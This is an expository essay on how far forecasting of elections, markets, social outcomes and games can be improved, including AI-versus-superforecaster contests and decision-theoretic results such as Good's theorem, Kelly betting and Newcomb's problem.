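Nobody has estimated a limit for forecasting elections, wars or box-office takings like the two weeks meteorologists give for weather. In 2026 two writers argued publicly about how far an AI could surpass people at forecasting such things. Daniel Reeves, who once studied forecasting at Yahoo, wrote in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather. He expects AI to become slightly better than the best human forecasters, though he thinks it will eventually be far better than people at most other things. In a footnote, he limits the claim to the next couple of years and concedes that an actual superintelligence might be different.

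Scott Alexander replied in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He thought there was about a 70% chance that AI would go far beyond the best human forecasters, and a 30% chance that it would level off at or slightly above them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already taken a position close to Reeves's. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes their prediction that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argue that forecasts of such events have a lot of unavoidable error and that trained people are already close to the limit this error sets. The first claim could be true without the second, as on Heninger's pinball table, where the limit was low but a player with ordinary eyesight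 was still far below it.

### Markets against simple models

Reeves's evidence comes from *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010), which compared prediction markets with polls and very simple statistical models. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability.

Their model for American football used only the usual home advantage and each team's share of wins in its last 16 games. Over about 7,000 games, the Las Vegas betting market predicted the final points difference only 3% more accurately than this model. For 97 films, a model that used the numbers of cinema screens and web searches came within 6% of the accuracy of the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market, in predicting opening-weekend revenue. In nearly 20,000 baseball games, the betting market and the model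 had the same error to two decimal places.

The percentages look different beside a forecast that ignores the particular game or film and always gives the average.

| | Average only | Simple model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football: typical error | 14.5 points | 13.7 points | 13.3 points |
| Football: squared error removed | 0 | 11% | 16% |
| Films: typical error | a factor of 6.7 | a factor of 2.0 | a factor of 1.9 |
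| Films: squared error removed | 0 | 87% | 88% |

The film results don't fit Reeves's comparison with next month's weather. A weather forecast for a particular day next month is barely better than the long-run average, but using two easily found numbers removed 87% of the squared error for films (measured on a logarithmic scale). Football fits the comparison better, since even the market removed only 16%.

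Alexander objected that 3% is a misleading way to describe the football result. The market's lead over the model was half as large as the improvement from knowing which teams were playing and how good they were. He also argued that sport is a bad guide to other events because its organisers design it to be unpredictable. Salary caps and draft systems keep teams evenly matched, since few people would watch a contest with an obvious winner.

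Goel and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the comparison using only games between a team that had won most of its recent matches and one that had lost most of them. The Las Vegas market was still only slightly more accurate, with a typical error of 13.2 points compared with the model's 13.5. The film results also partly answer the objection, because nobody designs a film's revenue to be hard to predict.

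Alexander was not convinced, because people forecast world events much better than sport. On Metaculus, a forecasting website whose questions are mostly about geopolitics, professional forecasters' Brier scores are 0.13 better than the score for saying 50% to everything. For football markets the difference is 0.04. Part of this gap comes from the choice of questions. About 70% of Metaculus questions resolve as "no", so always forecasting 30% would score 0.21 rather than 0.25, and the professionals' lead over that score is only about 0.09. The football market's lead over its own base rate is smaller still, at 0.03, so Alexander is right that the Metaculus questions are more predictable. But these leads measure how much uncertainty forecasters have already removed, and how close they are to the limit depends on how much more they could remove.

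Comparing two existing methods can't settle that either, because both may lack the same information. The football data offer better evidence. Gamblers in Nevada bet more than $1.1 billion on football in 2008, so anyone who could beat the market stood to make a lot of money, yet the market's forecasts were only slightly better than those based on three numbers. Alexander asked an AI to repeat the study with recent bets on much larger markets, and it reported almost the same result, though he couldn't follow its reasoning and doesn't vouch for it. Other public information apparently adds little to those three numbers. A better-informed agent might still improve on the market's forecasts by using facts the public lacks, such as a player's hidden injury.

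### Three guesses about the best possible forecaster

Alexander then tried to estimate how good a forecaster could be. He used a scale adapted from Metaculus, on which an average person scores 0, professional forecasters score about 35 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. He placed Samotsvety, a team he treats as the best in the world, at 40 to 50. He made three guesses, which he called anchors, about how far ahead of people the best possible AI would be. For each, he worked out what the AI would do when a prediction market stood at 50%.

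| Assumed lead of the best possible AI | Its score | Average probability it gives to what actually happens |
|---|---|---|
| As large as the lead of prediction markets over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| As large as Samotsvety's lead over other professionals | 65 | 56% |
| As large as the gap between top human chess players and perfect play | 85 | 62% |

For the chess anchor, Alexander noted that programs can now give the best human players a handicap of 2.4 pawns. He rounded this up to three pawns, about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He then assumed that the best possible forecaster would lead people by three times the gap between Samotsvety and other professionals.

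An average of 54% sounds like almost no improvement on 50%, but it requires fairly bold forecasts. Suppose the AI is well calibrated and announces 64% on half of these questions and 36% on the other half. An event to which it gives 64% happens 64% of the time, so the average probability it gives to what actually happens is

0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.54.

The AI has therefore moved each price up or down by 14 percentage points, and its expected Brier score is 0.23, compared with the market's 0.25. To reach 62%, it would have to forecast about 75% or 25%, for a score of 0.19. Even on Alexander's most optimistic anchor, most of the uncertainty in these questions would remain.

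The anchors give very different estimates when their inputs change. Alexander took Samotsvety's score of 50 from the team's own track-record page, which he described as something of an advertisement, and a reviewer suggested that 40 would be more realistic in messier conditions. Lowering the score from 50 to 40 cuts Samotsvety's lead over other professionals from 15 points to 5 and the second anchor's estimate from 65 to 45. The chess anchor's estimate falls further, from 95 to 55, because it adds three times the lead to Samotsvety's own score.

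A bigger problem is that the size of the gap in all three anchors comes from somewhere else. Chess is a particularly doubtful source because both players can see the whole board and nothing happens by chance, so the gap between people and perfect play comes entirely from imperfect reasoning. Forecasters of world events also lack information, and better reasoning can't fully make up for that. Alexander admitted that his calculations were rough and relied increasingly on AI. They show what a large improvement would look like, but they add little support to his 70%.

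### People against machines

Several organisations now run contests between human and AI forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose probability forecasts have proved unusually accurate. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and similar websites.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. If the top system, from the company Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, 41% of the time. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first to rank above the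 superforecasters' median forecast. The institute cautioned that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all dated from July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. The institute itself had warned that its statistical method for comparing old human forecasts with new AI ones becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but its objection is sound. The July result is evidence that AI matched a limited version of human forecasting.

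The company also pointed out that AI systems may get their accuracy from other people's forecasts. For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

Dominus (2026) worked out in *The Copier Line* how much the prices matter. The institute tests its baseline models with and without them, using an index on which always saying 50% scores 50. The typical model scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. So these models had almost no skill of their own on such questions, and adjusting the price made their forecasts slightly less accurate than the price itself.

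The superforecasters, who also saw the market prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Of 527 entries, only these two came close to demonstrably beating the market, and 442 did significantly worse. The test was somewhat harsh because it compared entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due, a price nobody had seen. Even so, a system that mostly reads market prices can match the traders, so its score doesn't show whether anyone could do much better. About half the market questions also had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which left little room for improvement.

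Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in a Metaculus contest where the human forecasts were as recent as the AI ones. The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the professionals gave the actual outcome to the probability the bots gave it. A lead of 0.26 is like giving the actual outcome a probability of 70.2% instead of 70.0%.

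The p-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. But the contest was too small to show that the teams were equal. Such a high p-value with such a small gap implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either team could have been giving 6% more probability to what happened. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, so the bots had improved a great deal. Scored individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

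De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in a separate Metaculus tournament as of 20 August that summer. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks the systems are not near their limit because some of their flaws look easy to fix. For example, they can't read certain web pages that people can. He expects it to be harder to fix their tendency to sometimes be overconfident or make mistakes in applying probability.

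### Forecasts of AI progress

The best forecasters have all made large errors in the same direction on one important subject, AI, which should not happen if they are near the limit of what can be forecast. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI solution to one of the prize problems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that only months earlier, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance of this happening in 2026.

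In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but their forecasts were among the most accurate. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that figure by July. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and thought he was being bold. AI had reached 94% by September.

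Some of the error came from poor inference. Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He needed no secret information to correct both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

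But counting the misses overstates the evidence that better forecasts were possible. The forecasts about revenue, mathematics and programming all depended on how fast AI would improve, so misjudging that one trend could explain most of the misses. Company leaders may also have done well because they had seen unreleased models, in which case their advantage was better information. And when a trend speeds up, the most optimistic forecasters look wise afterwards even if they had no better reasons than anyone else. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth so far.

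### Why a tie does not locate the ceiling

Suppose a team of people and a team of bots both have a Brier score of 0.12 on the same questions. Each score is the sum of an unavoidable part, which is the average of p(1 − p), and a part due to the team's errors. Both scores could be 0.12 whether the unavoidable part was 0.11 or 0.03.

It does help to know how much the two teams disagree. If they use the same information and both are at the ceiling for it, they must announce the same probabilities, because only the best forecast achieves the best score. If one team announces 60% and the other 80%, at least one of them is wrong about p. Whatever happens, the squared penalty for announcing the average, 70%, is lower than the average of the two teams' penalties by the square of half the gap, which here is 0.1² = 0.01. Two teams that tied at 0.12 and typically disagreed by 20 points could therefore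 score 0.11 by averaging their forecasts. The organisers of a contest can calculate this minimum room for improvement without knowing p for any question.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that market prices in a forecasting tournament were more accurate than a plain average of people's forecasts. But teams' forecasts beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected for poor calibration. The advantage was largest early in long-running questions. Arithmetic alone improved on both the market and the plain average, so neither can have been at the limit of accuracy.

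Agreement between two forecasters is harder to interpret, because they may both have found the right probability or may share a mistake. AI systems learn from what people write and often see the same market prices as human forecasters, so the two are likely to share many mistakes.

A clearer sign of a ceiling would be if AI systems stopped getting better at forecasting as they became more capable in general. Alexander expects to know within a year or two whether they level off near the human level. If they go far beyond it, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction will have failed. If they level off, the reason might still be the information the systems use rather than a limit on what can be forecast, as in Young's example of a forecaster who collects a million observations from an uninformative source.

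### Predicting children's lives

Social scientists have tried to measure the limit more directly, by giving many forecasters the same rich data. In 2020 Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and more than a hundred colleagues published the results of the Fragile Families Challenge. The challenge used data from a study that had followed several thousand American children born around 2000, most of them to unmarried parents.

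Researchers had interviewed the families when the child was born and again at ages one, three, five and nine. The organisers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables from these interviews, covering 4,242 families. They asked the teams to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether it had trouble paying for basic needs. Teams could build their models using the outcomes for half the families. The organisers kept back the outcomes of other families to test the models.

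For grades and material hardship, the best models' squared error was only about a fifth lower than that from always predicting the average. For the other four outcomes, it was about a twentieth lower. Many teams used sophisticated machine learning, but the best of them did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. Three were the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the fourth was usually the same outcome measured when the child was nine.

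The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to what happened. The size of a model's error depended mostly on which family it was predicting and very little on the method. Because the predictions disagreed so little, the teams had little to gain from pooling them. This suggests that they were near the best that existing methods could do with these data.

In a 2024 follow-up, Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues tried to explain the prediction error by interviewing 40 of the families in depth and breaking the error down mathematically. One part, which they called learning error, arises because an algorithm has too few examples to find the right pattern, or can't represent it. With about 2,000 families to learn from and 13,000 variables, an algorithm can easily miss a combination of circumstances that matters but occurs in only a few families. An agent with more examples, or a better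 understanding of how families work, could reduce this part of the error.

They called the other part irreducible error, meaning error that could not be reduced with the data they had. It includes error from things the survey didn't ask about or measured badly, and from events after the last interview. If a parent died when the child was 12, the data recorded at age nine might contain no sign that this would happen. Someone who kept in touch with the family would learn of the death and could improve the forecast for age 15. Whether any agent could have foreseen the death three years earlier depends on its cause. A heart scan might have revealed a disease, but no examination of the parent could have predicted a car crash.

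The challenge therefore shows that a child's life can be predicted only poorly from survey answers collected six years earlier. It is weak evidence about how well an agent could predict if it measured much more, or kept measuring.

### One music market in several worlds

History happens only once, so after a surprising success it is hard to tell whether forecasters missed something or things could easily have gone otherwise. Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (who later co-wrote *Prediction Without Markets*) avoided this problem by running the same market several times in an experiment called Music Lab, published in 2006.

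The researchers recruited 14,341 participants through the internet, who could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. They assigned some participants at random to an independent group, where nobody could see what others had chosen, and the rest to one of eight separate "worlds". There, each participant could see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world offered the same songs, drew on the same kinds of people and started with no downloads.

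The songs fared very differently from world to world. "Lockdown", by 52metro, came 26th of the 48 in the independent group, but first in one of the eight worlds and 40th in another. A song among the five most popular in the independent group had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five in a given world. Quality still mattered, because the best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well. When the researchers listed songs in order of downloads to make popularity more conspicuous, hits became bigger and harder to predict.

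No forecaster could have removed this uncertainty by studying the songs more carefully. The independent group's choices show how much people liked each song without influence from others. That is better information than a record company usually has, but it wasn't enough to predict the winners reliably. The worlds differed in which people arrived, in what order, and what the first of them happened to choose. A small early lead attracted more listeners and so grew, much as errors grow in a chaotic system.

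An agent that knew every visitor's tastes and the order in which they would arrive could have made better predictions, though nobody knows how much better, so the experiment does not establish irreducible uncertainty. An agent could also improve its predictions by waiting. A well-known model of this kind of market is an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Before the first draw, every long-run share of red is equally likely, so a forecaster has no reason to favour one share over another. If the first 98 draws produce equal numbers of red and blue, the long-run share of red will very probably be between 40% and 60%. In a market, early choices that nobody could predict likewise become information once people have made them, which is one reason it is easier to recognise a hit in its first week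 than to pick one beforehand.

### A game replayed a thousand times

Computer games can be replayed far more often than a music market. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations explore, trade and fight. The researchers had five computer-controlled civilisations play eight games to turn 60 and saved each one. They then continued every saved game 1,000 times to turn 210, changing only the seed that determines the game's random numbers. If an event happened in 300 of the 1,000 continuations, its probability was about 30%. This method gives a good estimate of p for each question, which is never available in real forecasting.

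Lee and colleagues gave 24 AI models a written report on each game at turn 60 and asked about later events. For the main set of 750 questions, they chose events with probabilities spread evenly between 5% and 95%. The average of p(1 − p) is then about 0.18, which is the best expected Brier score for anyone who doesn't know which seed will come up.

| Forecast | Error above the ceiling | Expected Brier score |
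|---|---|---|
| The true probabilities | 0 | 0.18 |
| Always 50% | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Average for similar questions in the other games | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Best AI model | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Average AI model | 0.14 | 0.32 |

Every model did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, although the even spread of probabilities made that forecast harder to beat than usual. On a separate set of rare events, which happened in about 2% of continuations on average, the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%. These errors are large, but Lee and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting wherever a model allowed it, so the scores don't show what the best AI systems can do.

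The gap of at least 0.10 between the models and the ceiling comes from both missing information and poor inference. The 1,000 continuations started from the complete saved game, while the models had only a summary a few thousand words long. Some of the gap may therefore be unavoidable for anyone who has only the summary. The averages from other games beat every model, but they are based on how those games turned out, which the models also lacked.

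Another simulation in the study, in which a disease spreads through a population, gives clearer evidence of poor inference. A standard set of epidemic equations, using only numbers in the report, predicted new infections better than 17 of the 24 models, so those 17 had the information they needed to do better. Models also make some of the same mistakes about real events. In the longest-range Freeciv forecasts, values that the models gave a 25% chance of being exceeded were exceeded about 56% of the time. When Lee and colleagues gave 28 models historical data on measles in the United States and asked for forecasts 20 weeks ahead, the true figure was above the forecast 82% of the time.

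Even the 0.18 is not a strict limit. As with the pseudorandom generators described earlier, an agent with the seed, the saved game and the program could work out every result and score 0.

Lee and colleagues suggest giving models different amounts of the saved game, which would help separate the two kinds of error. If a model scored much better with the whole saved game, its main problem had been missing information. If its score barely improved, the model was failing to use the information it had. Researchers can't do the same for an election, because they have neither a complete record of the starting state nor a thousand continuations to compare with the forecast.

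## What a better forecast is worth to a decision

An agent that cannot foresee an outcome can still choose well if it has good probabilities. Suppose a storm has a 20% chance of striking a coastal town tomorrow. Evacuating means a loss of 10 units whether or not the storm comes, and being caught in the storm means a loss of 100. If everyone stays, the average loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20, which is more than 10, so the town should evacuate.

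This is a simple use of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. The agent gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good or bad it would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines an act's expected utility as the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A rational agent picks an act with the highest expected utility. The agent can do this without knowing which outcome will occur, so even an ideal agent will often be disappointed. The town is right to evacuate on every day like this one, even though four out of five of those evacuations will turn out to be unnecessary.

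The town doesn't need an exact probability. Staying has an expected cost of 100 times the probability of a storm, so evacuating is cheaper whenever that probability is above 10%. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* shows that the threshold in problems of this kind is always the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. If better reasoning moved the estimate from 20% to 35%, the town would still evacuate.

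### Two storm forecasters

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) measures the value of a source of information by how much it raises the expected payoff of the agent's best choice. With perfect foresight, the town would evacuate only when a storm was coming, at an average cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2 a day. Perfect information is therefore worth 8 a day to the town, and no forecast can be worth more, however intelligent the forecaster.

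Suppose forecaster A is well calibrated and gives a storm a probability of 60% on a quarter of these days and 6.7% on the rest. The town evacuates on the 60% days, at a cost of 10, and stays put on the others, with an expected loss of 6.7. The average cost is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6.7 = 7.5, so A's forecasts are worth 2.5 a day.

Forecaster B, also well calibrated, gives a 90% chance on one day in eight and 10% on the others. B has the better Brier score, 0.09 compared with A's 0.107. But B's forecast never falls below the town's 10% threshold, so the town never has a reason to stay and the forecasts are worth nothing to it. A neighbouring town, where evacuation costs 50, would prefer B.

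| Cost of evacuating | Average cost with no forecast | With A | With B | With perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 2 |
| 50 | 20 | 17.5 | 15 | 10 |

Real forecasts also help some users and not others. Richardson examined ECMWF forecasts from the winter of 2001–02. They predicted, five days ahead, whether more than a millimetre of rain would fall in a day. A yes-or-no forecast gave users with thresholds around 30% up to 40% of the value of perfect foresight. Users with thresholds below 20% or above 60% gained nothing. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users because each could act at their own threshold.

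Richardson also explains that the percentage by which a forecaster improves on the base rate's Brier score equals the share of the possible savings that users would make if their thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. But in the few studies of real decisions, thresholds were mostly low: 12.5% for gritting winter roads, 2–5% for protecting orchards and 3% for drying raisins. For heavy rain, which fell on 2% of occasions, the forecasts improved the Brier score by only 6%, yet the users they suited best got about 60% of the value of perfect foresight. The narrow gaps between human and AI forecasters' Brier scores are therefore a poor guide to what a better forecast would be worth to a particular user.

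The storm example treats each day separately, but people who have evacuated for nothing may ignore the next order. Two in five evacuations based on A's forecasts would be false alarms. PreventionWeb's *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* describes a method that counts this loss of trust, along with losses that compound from one event to the next. The estimated value of a forecast depended heavily on the assumptions about compounding.

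### Why free information should not hurt

B's forecasts were worth nothing to the first town, but they did no harm. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of this idea in the 1920s, according to Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge*, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

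An agent that looks first can pick, for each possible result, an act that is at least as good, given that result, as the one it would have chosen without looking. Averaged over all the results, looking therefore does at least as well as not looking, and strictly better if there is any chance that the result will change the agent's choice. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise its citizens' total income and can do at least as well by choosing the best tax system for each state as by imposing one system on them all.

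Good's theorem holds only on average, so a racing tip can be worth hearing and still lead someone to back the wrong horse. The theorem assumes that getting the information requires no money, time or lost opportunities. It also assumes that looking changes nothing that matters to the decision. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure it is dry. Finally, the agent must be certain that it will update its probabilities correctly and then choose the best act. Someone who expects to panic on hearing the word "storm" may have good reason to avoid the forecast.

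Other people's reactions can make the second assumption false. Suppose a used car is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one is worth £4,000 to its owner and £5,000 to a buyer, and a bad one is worth nothing to either. If neither knows which it is, they can agree on £2,250. If the buyer knows that the owner has had the car inspected, but not the result, they can no longer agree on a sale. The owner would refuse less than £4,000 for a good car, and the buyer would not pay that much for a car that might be bad. Even if the inspection is free, it leaves the owner £250 worse off on average. According to Wheeler, defenders of Good's principle regard supposed exceptions as cases where learning has a hidden cost.

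Ahmed and Salow offer a stranger counterexample. A clock has one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions. A glance narrows the position to three, the true one and its two neighbours. For 60 cents, an observer can buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the position is odd, or one that pays a dollar if it is even. Neither ticket is worth buying without a glance. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so the observer buys the "even" ticket and loses. The observer loses in the same way at every position.

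The example works only if observers can't tell exactly which three positions are still possible after the glance. If they could, they would know that the hand was at the middle one. Ahmed and Salow accept that people naturally think they can always tell what their evidence is, but argue that this isn't obviously true. An agent with an exact record of its evidence would avoid the problem.

Skyrms extends the theorem to learning by thought alone, which requires only that the agent trust its own thinking. For example, if it supposes that an hour's thought will leave it 70% confident of something, it should be 70% confident on that supposition now. The agent then never expects more thinking to make its decision worse, as long as the time and effort spent thinking do no harm. For the town, the delay may do harm, because the storm could arrive first.

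### When one source is better for every decision

The two towns disagreed about which forecaster was better. The American statistician David Blackwell studied when such disagreements are impossible. In his ordering, one source is more informative than another if it is at least as useful in every decision problem. This is true exactly when the second source is a garbled version of the first, meaning that someone who has the first could imitate the second by adding random noise, without learning anything more about the world.

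One half of this is easy to see, because anyone who can imitate a source can do whatever its users do and so always match their results. The harder half is that if one source is not a garbled version of another, it must be better than the other for some decision. Blackwell proved this in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) for cases with two possible states of the world, such as storm or no storm. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he gave a new proof of the general result and extended it to sources with infinitely many possible signals.

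Neither storm forecaster's forecasts are a garbled version of the other's. Noise pulls probabilities towards the average, so adding it to A's forecasts could never produce a 90%, and adding it to B's could never produce a 6.7%. An agent that had all of a forecaster's information and could reproduce their reasoning would be at least as useful as that forecaster for every decision, but a better average score alone does not guarantee this.

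A more informative source can still fail to improve a particular decision. In one of Liang's exercises, an agent must say which of two equally likely states is true, using a test that is right 75% of the time. With a second, independent test, the agent is still right 75% of the time. If the two tests agree, it gives the answer it would have given after the first test alone, and if they disagree, it can only guess. A third test raises its accuracy to 84%.

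### How small advantages compound

A slightly better forecast may be worth little in one decision and a great deal over many, if the agent can reinvest its gains. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who can bet repeatedly at even odds and wins each bet with probability p. If the gambler always stakes the same fraction of their capital, it grows fastest in the long run when that fraction is 2p − 1. The number of doublings per bet is then

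1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Chance of winning | Fraction staked | Bets needed to double the capital |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 8% | about 217 |
| 62% | 24% | about 24 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 |

The growth rate of capital is roughly proportional to the square of the gambler's edge over 50%, so tripling the edge makes capital double about nine times as fast. The 54% in Alexander's table of the best possible forecasters is a different measure. It corresponds to winning 64% of such bets, which would double capital in about 17 bets.

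The gambler must be right about the size of the edge, because overconfidence can turn better information into a loss. Someone who wins 54% of the time but believes the figure is 62% will stake 24% of their capital on each bet. Their capital will then halve about every 69 bets, even though every bet is in their favour.

Expected winnings alone are a poor guide to how much to bet. A gambler with a true 62% chance of winning each bet would maximise expected capital by staking everything each time. After 24 bets, the expected capital would be about 175 times the original, but the gambler would have only about one chance in 96,000 of having any money left, and would be certain to go broke eventually.

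Kelly's result also requires that the gambler can reinvest his winnings. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but doesn't let him reinvest what he wins. This gambler should stake the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. If he wins 62% of his bets, he gains an average of 24 cents a week, only three times as much as if he wins 54%. Large investors face a similar problem when their own trades move prices against them, because they can't keep increasing their stakes at the same odds.

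### A predictor slightly better than chance

Forecasts can also matter to the agent whose behaviour they predict. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known example, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

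Suppose the predictor is right with probability a, whichever choice the agent makes. Evidential decision theorists treat a choice as evidence about what is in the box. They expect someone who takes one box to receive $1,000,000 × a on average, and someone who takes both to receive $1,000,000 × (1 − a) + $1,000. The first amount is larger when

a > 0.5005.

An evidential reasoner will therefore leave the $1,000 even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. Lewis (1979) derived this threshold in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* and pointed out that another person in the same situation could serve as the predictor. If two prisoners think somewhat alike, each one's choice is evidence about the other's.

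Causal decision theorists, including Lewis, count only what a choice causes. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 either way, so they would take both however accurate the prediction is, even at 100%. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 31% of philosophers surveyed in 2020 favoured taking one box and 39% favoured taking both.

The usual argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. With a predictor that is right 60% of the time, they receive $600,000 on average, while people who take both boxes receive $401,000. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes a case with several successive choices in which evidential reasoners predictably do worse. He argues that such comparisons give little reason to prefer either theory, because almost any theory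 does better than its rival in some case.

Good's theorem also fails for evidential reasoners. In Skyrms's example, the experimenter offers a free look inside the opaque box, and the predictor is just as accurate for people who get this offer. Evidential reasoners who looked would take both boxes whatever they saw. Taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so with a predictor that is 60% accurate, they would pay up to $199,000 not to look.

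The two camps can agree about what to do before the prediction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a causal theorist may think it rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, because that disposition can cause a favourable prediction. The predictor can be imperfect, since cultivating the disposition has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor detects dispositions with accuracy above the same 50.05%.

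### Choosing without trustworthy probabilities

So far every agent has had a probability to work with. Suppose now that the coastal town has no useful records, and experts put the chance of a storm anywhere between 5% and 40%. The town has a third option, which is to hire buses for 3 and wait. If a storm then approaches, a hurried evacuation costs another 15.

| | Storm | No storm | Largest regret |
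|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hire buses and wait | 18 | 3 | 8 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 90 |

A cautious planner might minimise the worst possible cost, which means evacuating now. Another might use minimax regret, which means minimising the maximum regret. Regret is how much more an option costs than the best option would have cost in the same circumstances. If no storm comes, for example, evacuating now costs 10 more than doing nothing. Hiring the buses has the smallest maximum regret, 8, so this planner would choose it.

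A robust choice does acceptably well across the whole range of plausible probabilities. If the chance of a storm is p, hiring the buses costs 3 + 15p on average, which is less than either alternative for any p between about 4% and 46%. The experts don't have to settle their disagreement, because the same option is best across their whole range. Hiring the buses is a good choice because, for 3, the town can put off the expensive decision until it knows more.

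Oddly, an option that nobody would choose can change how minimax regret ranks the others. If doing nothing were impossible, the largest regret from evacuating now would fall from 10 to 7, because the cheapest remaining option when no storm comes costs 3. Evacuating now would then beat waiting with the buses. Minimax rules also give full weight to remote possibilities. Suppose that in one storm out of a thousand the warning comes too late for the buses. The worst cost of waiting rises to 103 and its largest regret to 93, so minimax regret again favours evacuating now. Yet with a 20% chance of a storm, this possibility raises the average cost of waiting by less than 0.02.

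Bayesians, who express all uncertainty as probabilities, reply that nobody can avoid them. Statisticians call a decision rule admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, argued that careful study of such rules leads almost inevitably to personal probabilities. For example, if the town evacuates at once instead of hiring buses, it acts as though the chance of a storm were at least 46%. A Bayesian would ask whether the town believes that and, if not, why it is paying the extra cost.

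This is a strong reply to anyone who uses a minimax rule without checking what it implies. But working out a probability from a choice doesn't make that probability reliable. Even Good, whose theorem uses exact probabilities, considered partially ordered probabilities more fundamental. These don't always say which of two events is more likely. In the bus example the dispute doesn't affect the decision, because any single probability in the experts' range leads to the same choice. It matters when the range includes a threshold at which the best choice changes.

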